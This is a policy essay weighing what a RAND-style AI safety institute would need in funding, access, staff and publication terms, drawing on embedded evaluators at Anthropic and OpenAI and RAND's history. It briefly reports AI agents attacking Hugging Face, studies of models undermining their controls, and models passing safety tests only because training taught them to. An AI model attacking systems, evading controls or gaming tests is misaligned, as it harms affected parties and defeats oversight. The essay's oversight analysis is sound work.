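One of Wallsten's own examples, Meta's Oversight Board, shows how to combine an endowment with someone who has to listen. Meta, which owns Facebook and Instagram, put $280 million into an irrevocable trust for the board, which reviews decisions to remove or keep individual posts. The board's decisions on those posts bind Meta. Wallsten admires the trust but criticises the board's narrow scope. That scope is probably one reason Meta accepted the arrangement, since no company is likely to let outsiders make its largest decisions.

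An AI company could accept a weaker obligation on a wider range of subjects. It could promise to answer each of the institute's findings in writing by a fixed date and to explain any recommendation it rejected. The institute would keep its endowment whatever the company answered. The institute would have much less influence than RAND had in 1953, but the company's managers would at least have to read its work.

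Having several funders can also protect independence, and Wallsten is right that a single funder can close an institution by withdrawing. But RAND's experience shows that several paying clients can be a burden. According to Asterisk, RAND's growing list of clients made it harder to schedule researchers' work, because each client expected a different standard and new contracts took more effort to set up. Administrative costs rose sharply. An AI institute could avoid most of these problems by taking general donations from several sources and refusing money that comes with assignments.

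A willing client may also lack the power to act. Mayor John Lindsay of New York later asked RAND to help improve the city's police department. RAND found that when officers were charged with a crime or with abusing a citizen, fewer than 5 percent of the cases led to more than a reprimand. Someone leaked the findings to the *New York Times*, and many police officers concluded that RAND was the mayor's mouthpiece. Pressure from the police unions then forced RAND to retract its proposals. AI policy resembles New York more than the Air Force of the 1950s, because companies, legislators, agencies and foreign governments can all obstruct a proposal.

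Wallsten's preference for a distant site also assumes that the institute has a client. Santa Monica was far enough from the Pentagon for researchers to think in peace, but RAND's staff often flew to Washington to brief officials, who listened because the Air Force had paid for the work. Without a client like that, officials might ignore an institute in a quiet town. Distance from the AI companies could protect its independence more than distance from the capital, particularly if the companies had paid for its endowment.

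### How much a strategist needs to see

Wallsten argues that the institute can do without inside access because Schelling and Wohlstetter did not need enriched uranium to develop deterrence theory. In his view, they needed only broad facts about the technology, such as how destructive the bombs were and how fast they could arrive.

Schelling's argument about the burglar and the householder needs no secret information, but Wohlstetter's basing study depended on secret details of SAC's bases and warning times. Augenstein's missile report depended on the destructive power of future bombs, and even that broad fact was secret.

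To judge whether a leading AI developer could safely pause, a strategist needs to know how much AI models speed up the research that produces better models. Suppose, with invented numbers, that a developer is six months ahead of its only rival and pauses for six months to work on safety, while the rival keeps working at ordinary speed. If AI makes the leader's research 1.2 times as fast as the rival's after the pause, the leader will be about five weeks ahead at the end of the year (6 + 6 × 1.2 − 12 = 1.2 months). If AI makes it three times as fast, the leader will be a year ahead (6 + 6 × 3 − 12 = 12 months).

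METR, a nonprofit that evaluates frontier models, studied AI R&D acceleration from inside Anthropic, a leading developer. *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) gives METR's main conclusions about risk, but Anthropic removed most of the evidence that METR's researchers had found most informative, saying it could help competitors. A scholar at Wallsten's institute could use those conclusions but could not check them, and METR's researchers were themselves very unsure how to interpret much of the evidence.

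The institute would also struggle with its yearly assessment of safety policies. If a company promises to monitor everything its AI agents do on its own computers, an outsider can read the promise, but only someone inside can find out whether the monitors cover every agent and whether anyone responds to the alarms. Apollo Research's *Embedded Evaluators are necessary for meaningful external testing* (2026) argues that outsiders who examine only the finished model start too late, because some of the worst risks may arise while a company is using a model internally. Its example is the attack by OpenAI's agents on Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models, in the summer of 2026. The behaviour behind the attack arose well before outside testers usually see a model. Apollo tests frontier models and wants to do this inside work itself, so it has an interest in the conclusion, but its example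 is strong.

Developing better concepts may also require information from inside AI companies. Cotra (2026), in *Evidence about risk should be transparent*, worried that talk of "auditing" these companies is premature because there are no settled methods for measuring whether powerful systems might try to escape human control. A model may do well on a safety test because it is safe, or because its training taught it to pass that kind of test. This supports Wallsten's view that the subject needs basic research before inspectors. But to tell the two explanations apart, a researcher will usually need to know how the company trained the model.

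Wallsten's strongest reason for refusing access is that a company can take it away. Researchers who depend on access may soften their criticism to keep it, while his scholars would have no access to lose. Without access, they could still do good work on treaties, verification and bargaining between governments, but they would need a partner with access for questions about what happens inside a company.

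### Who pays and who listens today

Several kinds of organisation already do parts of this work. None has RAND's old combination of a patron, a user and access to secrets.

| Arrangement | Who pays | Who must listen | What its staff can see |
|---|---|---|---|
| RAND in the 1950s | Mainly the Air Force | The Air Force, which could reject the advice | Military secrets, and some atomic ones |
| Research groups on AI policy, including parts of RAND | Mostly short-term grants | Nobody | No guaranteed view inside AI companies |
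| American and British government institutes | Taxpayers | The departments they belong to, which can also change their mission | In Britain, some models before release |
| METR at Anthropic | METR's donors | Anthropic, which decides what to do | Internal tools, much as Anthropic's own risk assessors can |
| Transluce at OpenAI | Transluce, with computing paid for by OpenAI | A board committee, which receives the full findings | A handful of models and selected records |

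RAND still has wealthy clients. It brought in more than $350 million in 2022, according to Asterisk, much of it from military contracts. But Wallsten groups RAND's AI policy work with other scattered efforts that rely on short-term grants, which make it hard to plan ten years of research. Some groups also depend heavily on one donor. The Center for Security and Emerging Technology at Georgetown University has received more than $100 million since 2019, mainly from the foundation Open Philanthropy.

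Foundation money protects researchers from AI companies but can drive away part of their audience. *Inside the scramble for trusted AI cops* (Curi, 2026) reports that critics have attacked some evaluators for their close ties to effective altruism, a movement that tries to find the most effective ways to do good and has paid for much research on AI risk. An official who distrusts the donors may dismiss a finding without reading it. RAND rarely had this problem in the 1950s, because the Air Force was both its funder and its audience.

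### Government institutes

The American and British governments founded AI safety institutes in 2023. The American one, at the National Institute of Standards and Technology, had a budget of only $10 million. In June 2025 the Commerce Department renamed it the Center for AI Standards and Innovation, and the commerce secretary described its earlier mission as "censorship". The British institute had £100 million, recruited staff from OpenAI, DeepMind and Oxford, and tested at least 16 models before release. In February 2025 it became the AI Security Institute, with a narrower scope.

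Wallsten treats these as two examples of the same failure and writes that the government dismantled the American institute. That seems too strong. By his own March 2026 inventory, the American center was still setting standards and identifying risks. The British institute lost part of its name and scope, but it has shown that a government can build serious technical expertise, and METR lists it as a partner.

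Both cases show how easily a government can change the purpose of a body it owns. The Air Force could not do this to RAND, which was a separate corporation whose contract promised independence. But a government institute is closer to the people who write the laws than any endowed institute would be. A government could try to get both advantages by giving a long, broad contract to an outside nonprofit, as the Air Force did. The contractor would still have to negotiate with AI companies for access, unless the law gave it a right to see their models.

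### Assessors inside the companies

The closest equivalent to RAND's access to secrets is that of embedded assessors, outside evaluators who work inside an AI company with access comparable to that of its staff. In September 2026 Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, committed the company to hosting them. On 15 October, Anthropic's *An update on independent evaluators* (2026) announced that a team from METR had started work. The team has six people, according to EconoTimes' *Anthropic Gives Six METR Employees Access to Internal AI Tools* (2026). Anthropic provides their equipment and workspace, and they can publish their findings, subject to redactions.

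METR is funded by donations, though AI companies give it free use of their models. In August 2026 METR reported about $71 million in new commitments over six months, enough to run Wallsten's institute for about six years. Evidently a nonprofit that studies AI risk can raise large sums without selling its services to AI companies.

Anthropic wrote that its evaluators should not hold its shares or depend on it financially or operationally. METR largely meets the financial condition. It is harder to see how Accenture, the consulting firm Anthropic chose as another evaluator, will meet it. Anthropic announced in *Partnering with Accenture on embedded evaluation* (2026) that the two companies each expected to invest at least $1 billion in this kind of work over five years. Accenture also makes money by helping businesses adopt AI. Anthropic acknowledged in the announcement that independent evaluation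 had no settled funding system.

Gyges (2026), in *Is METR A Meaningful Check On Anthropic?*, argues that it is not, because METR has too few people, some of its staff are socially close to people at AI companies, and Anthropic can withdraw any authority it has given. Amodei had compared embedded assessors to the government supervisors who work inside banks. Gyges is right that this comparison overstates the assessors' independence, since a bank cannot remove its supervisors.

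But RAND had no authority over the Air Force either, and its ties to its client were at least as close. It got its way in 1962 because the Air Force could not easily replace it. AI companies are in a stronger position than the Air Force was, since they employ many of the leading experts on their own models. They need outside assessors mainly because the public will not take their word that a model is safe, and a company could meet that need with a less demanding assessor.

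OpenAI's program is narrower. On 12 September its chief executive, Sam Altman, promised "employee-like access" to independent evaluators. OpenAI's *Our first phase of embedded assessments*, published on 16 November, named four organisations:

- Apollo Research will investigate whether models try to undermine the controls on them. Apollo Research's *A Pilot Towards Embedded Evaluations* (2026) gives the terms as six people for four months, with limited rules of access.
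- METR will look for misbehaviour in OpenAI's largest run of reinforcement learning, a stage of training in which a model learns from rewards.
- Transluce will review OpenAI's own tests for deception, manipulation and similar behaviour.
- Goodfire will study the internal workings of models during training.

Transluce's *Announcing an Embedded Assessment Pilot with OpenAI* gives an unusually clear account of one agreement. Transluce's staff have six weeks, starting in early December. They can use a handful of models, including at least one unreleased model, and can read the models' raw reasoning and many records of past tests. OpenAI approves the staff and decides on any request for more access. Transluce takes no payment and says its access is "not comparable" to an employee's.

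Critics have focused on assessors' conversations with OpenAI's staff. Sydney Von Arx, who founded the AI safety group Nightingale, told NPR that only two of the four organisations seemed free to talk to employees and that none could read the company's internal messages (*OpenAI announces new AI safety program; researchers worry it won't be enough*, 2026). If an employee OpenAI has not pre-approved contacts Apollo, Apollo must tell the company before discussing anything substantive with them. OpenAI replied that assessors could ask to speak to more people and that it expected to deepen the relationships over time.

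Von Arx's complaint matters because employees can point out problems that an outsider would not think to look for. The SAC staff who helped Wohlstetter's team might have done less if they had needed approval for each conversation.

In *OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators*, Mowshowitz (2026) welcomed the program as a credible, voluntary start but concluded that it fell short of Altman's promise. He also thought Goodfire's part looked much like contract work, because its main readers will be OpenAI's own researchers. This is a fair criticism of Goodfire as an independent check. But RAND was a contractor too, and it influenced the Air Force partly because its studies helped officers do their jobs. For the same reason, Goodfire may change more at OpenAI than an assessor who writes mainly for the public.

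An assessor also needs someone to appeal to when the people it works with refuse to listen. According to Asterisk, when LeMay resisted the basing study, Wohlstetter went over his head to the secretary of defense. Transluce can take a dispute about access or redactions to OpenAI's executives and then to the Safety and Security Committee of the OpenAI Foundation's board. The committee will also receive Transluce's complete findings. It is a useful audience, but it belongs to the organisation under assessment. The secretary of defense could overrule an Air Force general, and Transluce's agreement gives no comparable outsider a role.

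### Can anyone recreate RAND's position?

In their Asterisk article, Pradyumna Prasad and Jordan Schneider conclude that nobody can replicate the conditions that produced early RAND. They argue that branches of the American military no longer write blank checks to think tanks to beat the Soviet Union. They still see lessons for modern institutions in RAND's talent, its culture and the freedom it gave researchers.

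Their conclusion seems right, but the best reason for it is now the lack of a single client that pays for the research, owns the secrets and has to make the decision, rather than a lack of money. METR's $71 million and the sums that Anthropic and Accenture expect to spend suggest that AI evaluation is not short of patrons. The United States government was close to being such a client in 1950, when it made and owned every American atomic bomb. If the Air Force and the Atomic Energy Commission agreed to show RAND something, nobody else had to consent. Private companies build the leading AI models, so a government that wanted RAND-style advice on them would first need a law or a bargain with the companies.

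Other objections to nuclear analogies concern the technology. Wallsten, who makes the comparison himself, cites a review by the researcher Matthijs Maas, who found that analogies with nuclear weapons, aviation and other technologies can mislead by bringing in governance assumptions that do not fit AI. Talk of nuclear strategy can also make people assume that AI threatens human extinction. Wallsten does not argue this, only that people once built new tools for thinking about an unfamiliar problem and could do so again.

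Even this modest comparison has limits. Schelling's theories concerned two main rivals, which form a single pair. Twenty governments and companies form 190 pairs, and the mathematics of the 1950s had little to offer for so many. A country needs uranium or plutonium to build a bomb, but anyone can easily copy a model once its developer has released the weights, the numbers that training produces. The same model can help design a medicine or a poison, so there is no clear line between peaceful and military use. An attack by AI may also be hard to trace.

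Some of the contrasts between nuclear weapons and AI are weaker than they look. RAND badly overestimated the Soviet missile force, although Wallsten writes that nuclear strategists could roughly observe their opponents' capabilities. AI development is also partly visible, because training the most capable models takes many specialised chips and a lot of electricity. The researcher Mauricio Baker has argued that inspectors could eventually check these about as well as they check nuclear materials.

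These differences are good reasons not to borrow RAND's theories unchanged, but they matter less for the design of an institute, which depends more on who owns the technology. According to EconoTimes, Anthropic has set itself a deadline of 15 December 2026 to propose how governments could support embedded evaluators, including their funding, access and independence. The Air Force also wrote the terms on which RAND would study it, but it answered to a president and a Congress that could change those terms.

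## Staff, publication and time in an AI safety institute

An AI safety institute depends on others for money and access, but it can decide whom to hire, what publication terms to accept and how long to spend on a study. RAND did well on all three, partly because it had few rivals for staff and about fifteen years to work out which questions mattered. An AI institute would have to compete for staff with much richer rivals and would probably have less time.

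### Competing with the AI companies for staff

Bruno Augenstein, who wrote RAND's missile report, tried to explain the organisation's early success in an internal memo. According to Asterisk's summary, he thought RAND had the best people and the best computers, welcomed individual quirks and spared its researchers micromanagement and red tape. RAND could also offer good pay, access to military secrets and a cause. Hounshell wrote that RAND's aim "was nothing short of the salvation of the human race".

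A scientist in 1950 could hardly find RAND's combination of freedom, secrets, computers and a cause anywhere else. Universities offered freedom but no access to bomber plans, and RAND built one of the world's first computers. Today the frontier AI developers have the computers and the secrets, and their safety teams can also offer a cause. A nonprofit's main advantage is freedom, above all to criticise the companies in public.

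An AI safety institute cannot compete with AI companies on pay. In June 2025 Sam Altman said that Meta had offered some of OpenAI's staff signing bonuses of $100 million. Altman had some reason to make a rival's offers sound desperate, and only a handful of people could have expected one. Still, one such bonus would fund Wallsten's proposed institute for more than eight years.

Requiring independence widens the pay gap. AI companies pay their staff partly in shares, and Anthropic wants its evaluators to hold none. A researcher who leaves a company to assess it must therefore give up the shares as well as the salary. RAND offered Andrew Marshall 50 percent more than his only other job offer, whereas an AI institute will mostly attract people who care less about money or who come from universities and government, where salaries are lower. The British government's institute recruited such people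 from OpenAI and DeepMind, presumably without matching their pay there.

Plenty of people want to work on AI policy. The Federation of American Scientists, a nonprofit that works on science policy, had more than 3,700 applicants for its 2026 policy fellowship, according to its *From 3,700 Applicants We Announce the 2026 AI Safety Fellows*. RAND had to hold a conference to interest social scientists in its subject, which an AI institute clearly would not need to do. But the applicants had policy ideas on many subjects, so their number is a poor guide to how many people could examine a company's training methods and find what the company had missed.

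One of the fellows' proposals would avoid some of the hiring. The Defense Department would pay existing research centers, including the Institute for Defense Analyses, to test AI models against the government's classified standards for cyber abilities. These centers already have secure facilities and staff with clearances, and their agreements with the government limit outside work, so AI companies would not be paying them. FAS roughly estimates the cost at $30–75 million in the first year and $20–50 million a year after that. Even the low end is well above Wallsten's whole budget, which suggests technical testing costs far more than research on concepts.

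RAND's habit of hiring through acquaintances would be riskier for an AI institute. METR has disclosed that some of its staff have strong social ties to employees of AI companies, and that it shares a research center, Constellation, with some of those employees. Gyges, who quotes the disclosure, argues that METR would probably have to withdraw from assessing Anthropic if it had to meet the standards for accountants, who cannot audit people they have lived with or dated. This standard is sensible for staff who write assessments, but applying it to everyone would exclude many of the people who understand the work best, because the field is small and its members know each other.

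### Mixed teams

Wallsten wants his institute to cover six fields, from economics and game theory to military strategy and AI safety. With 14 resident scholars, it would have two or three from each field. A mathematician at RAND had a department of colleagues, but a game theorist at Wallsten's institute would have only one or two others in the same field.

Putting people from different fields in one organisation does not make them work together. Diana Rhoten, who studied interdisciplinary research centers, found in 2004 that many were loose networks of individuals and few were groups working together on a defined problem. Parts of RAND had the same problem, such as the physicists, who worked behind an electronic door.

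RAND's successful mixed teams usually had a specific question that no single member could answer. Wohlstetter's team had only four people (two economists, an engineer and a logician), all working on where to base bombers. So a small institute can reproduce a mixed team if it picks the question first and then looks for the people. Wallsten would do roughly the opposite and let scholars, rather than a program, set the direction of research, because he thinks that protects their independence. It probably does, but it also makes the outcome Rhoten described more likely.

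### The closure of the Future of Humanity Institute

A university could give a small institute the departments it lacks. Oxford did this for the Future of Humanity Institute, which the philosopher Nick Bostrom founded in 2005, and housed it in the Faculty of Philosophy. Wallsten calls it arguably the most influential research group on AI governance in the world. Its income grew from roughly £1 million a year to several million, mostly from donors such as Open Philanthropy and the Musk Foundation.

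By the institute's own account, in 2020 the faculty stopped it from raising money or hiring, and in late 2023 the faculty decided not to renew the remaining staff's contracts. The institute closed on 16 April 2024. Donors were willing to fund it to the end, but it needed the faculty's permission to spend donations on new staff.

This account comes mainly from one side, and a philosophy faculty might reasonably object to running a fast-growing institute whose staff were often not philosophers. Project RAND also outgrew a host with different aims. It left Douglas Aircraft after about two and a half years because its client approved and the Ford Foundation lent it working capital, while Oxford's institute stayed with its host for almost nineteen years. An institute that starts inside a university would do well to agree at the start on how it could leave and who would fund the move.

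### What assessors can publish

RAND's researchers needed permission from both their managers and the government to publish, and either could keep a whole study secret. METR has better terms at Anthropic. According to Boero's *Six évaluateurs indépendants s'installent chez Anthropic* (2026), the company can require METR to remove sensitive information but cannot veto its conclusions.

METR can also tell readers when Anthropic has used this right and whether a finding depends heavily on what Anthropic removed. METR's November report on AI research at Anthropic has a table of the important evidence that METR could and could not discuss. METR could not describe some redactions clearly without revealing what Anthropic wanted to hide. Still, readers know roughly how much is missing, which outsiders could not tell with RAND's secret reports.

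Deeper access seems to have led to more redactions. For its *Updated Review of "Risks from automated R&D" section*, which covered an Anthropic risk report from February 2026, METR read five passages that Anthropic had left out of the public version and got answers to more than two dozen questions. Anthropic asked for no specific redactions in that review. In November, METR knew far more but could publish only a minority of its best evidence.

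Other assessors have weaker rights. According to Radar Digital's *OpenAI and Anthropic sought control over AI audits* (2026), Reuters found that both companies had sought control over what assessors published, and Anthropic acknowledged that it approves its newer evaluators' reports. Under terms OpenAI announced in November, its four assessors publish independently, but OpenAI can remove confidential information and ask for a delay.

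A dispute over how much AI had sped up Anthropic's research shows why these terms matter. The public version of an August 2026 company report said that the speed-up was considerable, "but not yet by a factor of 2". *Twice as Fast, Mostly Redacted* (Brinsa, 2026) compares this version with the private one, which METR read. Anthropic's central estimate was just under two. The company thought this was more likely to be too high than too low, but also wrote that the overall speed-up might plausibly have passed two. METR calculated a figure of 1.97 from one of the company's indicators, and suggested that "roughly two" would have told readers more than "less than two".

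Under its safety policy, Anthropic counts progress as "dramatically accelerated" when it is twice as fast as the fastest sustained rate before AI contributed much to the research, and when AI is a plausible cause (Cotra, 2026, *AI is dramatically accelerating AI research right now*). The difference between 1.97 and 2 times that rate is far too small to measure. Cotra, who works at METR but had not seen the unredacted report, concluded from the public version that Anthropic had probably already crossed the threshold. So even a heavily redacted report let an outsider question whether the company was following its own policy, though she had to trust METR's reading of the evidence.

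Companies have some good reasons to withhold findings. Anthropic says that information could help malicious actors or could be commercially sensitive, such as details of computing and training. The first reason is like the case for hiding the location of bomber bases. In the spring of 2026 Anthropic limited the release of Claude Mythos Preview because the model was so good at finding and exploiting weaknesses in software. An assessor who published exactly how it broke into a widely used program would give attackers instructions.

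The commercial reason for redaction is harder to judge. A company would want to hide information that could help its competitors, but the public might also want it hidden, because a faster race could leave less time for safety work. Outsiders cannot tell which motive led to a particular redaction. An institute could accept security redactions more readily and ask for an end date on commercial ones, since most trade secrets in this industry will be worth little after a year or two. RAND's experience supports a fixed date, since even a memorandum at the lowest classification level stayed secret for 63 years.

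RAND's usual practice of publishing its methods and classifying its findings would not work well for an AI safety institute. If an assessor publishes a safety test, companies may train on it, deliberately or by accident, and later models may then pass it without being any safer. Test results are often harmless to publish, so the institute would often do better to publish them and keep the test questions private.

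Who gets the full version also matters. RAND's secret studies reached the generals who could act on them. METR's complete evidence stays with Anthropic, which already had it, so redactions keep it from everyone who might make the company act. The FAS proposal would address this by sending the research centers' full classified reports to the government. Officials would learn more than they do now, though the public might learn even less than it does from METR.

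### How much time an institute has

Nuclear weapons advanced quickly while RAND studied them. The hydrogen device of 1952 was several hundred times as powerful as the Hiroshima bomb, equivalent to doubling about every ten months for seven years. RAND struggled to keep up, and Wohlstetter and Hoffman were already studying the missile threat before their basing study came out. But bombers, bases and radar stations took years to build, so when the basing team began in 1951, it could safely assume that SAC would still rely mainly on the B-47 in 1956.

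METR measures AI models by their time horizon, the length of task a model completes half the time. Its researchers give models a large set of mostly software tasks and estimate how long each would take a skilled person. Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues (2026) found in *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* that the time horizon is doubling about every 3.6 months and has reached as much as 27 hours for public models.

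At that rate, the length of tasks the best models can handle would double ten times during a three-year study, an increase of about a thousand times. The basing study took nearly that long. Nobody knows whether the trend will last three years, but if publication of an assessment is delayed by even three months, the best models can handle tasks about 1.8 times as long by the time anyone reads it.

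The doubling time seems fairly solid. ErnestScribbler (2026), in *Robustness check of METR’s time horizon trend*, reanalysed the data to allow for uncertainty in how long people take, including attempts in which they failed. The doubling time changed by less than 10 percent in every version. The horizons were much less certain, and a systematic error in the human times could make them 2.3 times too high or too low. This hardly matters for planning an institute, because at the current rate the horizons grow by a factor of 2.3 in a little over four months. The doubling time could still be wrong if METR used more skilled people on the harder tasks, a possible bias that remains untested.

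A more serious limitation is that a computer can check the answers to these tasks. Epoch AI's *Have AI capabilities accelerated* found acceleration mainly in programming and mathematics, which companies have targeted and where automatic checking makes training easier. METR also asked models to design new AI evaluations, and its staff found none of them useful, according to Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026). However, METR rated newer models "borderline above the bar" on this task, up from "clearly below the bar" a year earlier.

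Company policies also change quickly. In February 2026 Anthropic, citing competitive pressure, dropped its categorical promise not to train models above certain capability thresholds without proven safeguards. Another version of its policy took effect in July. Wallsten's institute would assess such policies once a year, so its 2026 assessment could easily have described a policy that Anthropic had since replaced.

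### Whether AI can speed up the institute

An institute would have its own AI tools, which are already a great help for some work. For example, AI wrote practically all of the code for ErnestScribbler's reanalysis, in which one outsider checked a result that companies and governments rely on. The author could not test one bias because only METR had the data, and had to ask METR for it.

The gain is smaller for a study like Wohlstetter's. Suppose a three-year study spends 12 months on calculation and 24 months on choosing the question, talking to officials and persuading people. If AI makes the calculation ten times as fast, the study still takes about 25 months, long enough for seven of METR's doublings. RAND's worst failures were failures of judgement. Paxson's bombing study went wrong because he left out the shortage of bombs. Today's models could do his arithmetic almost instantly, but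 choosing what to maximise is closer to the tasks on which METR still finds them weak.

The companies have the same tools, and usually get better ones first. Mowshowitz (2026), in *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027*, summarises METR's estimate that capabilities at Anthropic are advancing about twice as fast as they did between March 2024 and October 2025, with a plausible range of 1.3 to 3 times. RSI is recursive self-improvement, in which AI systems build better AI systems. Mowshowitz and Cotra both note that a simple extrapolation would put full RSI or superintelligence less than a year or so away, though both call it naive.

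Wallsten argues that rapid progress makes basic research on governance more urgent, because rules that rest on a poor understanding may be hard to undo. That is a good argument if there are ten years to use the research, but if there are only two, an institute that spends its first five years building concepts will miss the decisions it was meant to inform. It could reduce that risk by starting with questions it can answer in a few months. RAND's program budget was useful to McNamara in 1961 because the work was already finished, and an institute could likewise work out in advance what governments should do if AI progress is slow, fast or very fast.

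### "AGI Rideout"

An institute can also save time by borrowing old concepts. *The AGI Rideout Strategy for Reducing Strategic Risk and Promoting Stability* (Frelinger and Mueller, 2026), which RAND published in April, draws on the developments that stabilised the nuclear rivalry. AGI is artificial general intelligence, AI that can do most intellectual work at least as well as people. To nuclear strategists, "riding out" an attack meant absorbing it before retaliating.

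Frelinger and Mueller worry about an all-out race in which each country believes that the first to build AGI will gain an overwhelming and lasting advantage. They want the United States to make its AI industry and infrastructure more resilient and to develop ways to counter an adversary's AI-enabled weapons. Their strategy aims to avoid disaster however AI develops and to keep as many options open as possible, rather than to win the race or slow it down.

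The borrowed idea is survivability. Wohlstetter and Hoffman argued that vulnerable bombers made both countries "trigger happy". Similarly, a country that expects to be helpless if its rival builds AGI first has a reason to sabotage the rival's data centers before that happens.

The surprise-attack model shows how far resilience resembles protecting bombers. A government attacks when it thinks the probability that its rival will get AGI first is greater than *a/b*, where *a* is its loss from attacking the rival's AI program and *b* is its loss if the rival gets AGI first. If *a* is 40 and *b* is 100, the government attacks once it puts the probability above 0.4. If resilience cuts *b* to 50, the threshold rises to 0.8. Protecting bombers also raised the threshold, but it did so by increasing the losses an enemy would suffer from attacking, while resilience reduces what a country fears losing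 if it waits.

Resilience has the same drawback as Kahn's fallout shelters. A country that can withstand a rival's AGI may also be better able to withstand the rival's retaliation. If *a* falls from 40 to 15 while *b* falls to 50, the threshold drops to 0.3, and the resilient country is more dangerous than before. *Promoting Stability on the Path to Superintelligence*, Mazarr's essay for RAND's center on the geopolitics of AGI, combines resilience with mutual restraint and assurances. This would help, but it needs the rival's cooperation, which Frelinger and Mueller's measures do not.

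An anonymous critique, *Analytical Evaluation Report* (2026), makes a stronger objection. Frelinger and Mueller suggest that the benefits of AGI may spread slowly and that fast followers may catch up. The critique replies that AGI, unlike a warhead, may improve itself, so riding out the transition might only postpone defeat. Twenty surviving bombers can destroy twenty cities whether the enemy has 100 bombers or 1,000, but AI systems that survive an attack are worth much less if the rival's are far better. Suppose one country is six months behind another and both advance at METR's rate. The leader's systems can handle tasks about three times as long. If the leader then advances twice as fast for a year, its systems can handle tasks 32 times as long. Task length is a crude measure of national power, but the example shows how a gap that a country could ride out might become too large within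 a year.

Wohlstetter and Hoffman's shelters had a similar weakness, because they worked only while missiles were inaccurate. A useful next study would estimate how large a rival's lead could grow before resilience failed.

Frelinger and Mueller are also concerned with rival states, whereas an AI safety institute would worry just as much about a country's own AI systems. Deterrence doesn't prevent accidents, and the agents that attacked Hugging Face in July were working for an American company. Resilience would help more, because networks that can withstand a foreign attack should also limit the damage from a domestic failure, just as SAC's fail-safe procedure was useful against false alarms even if the Soviet Union never attacked.
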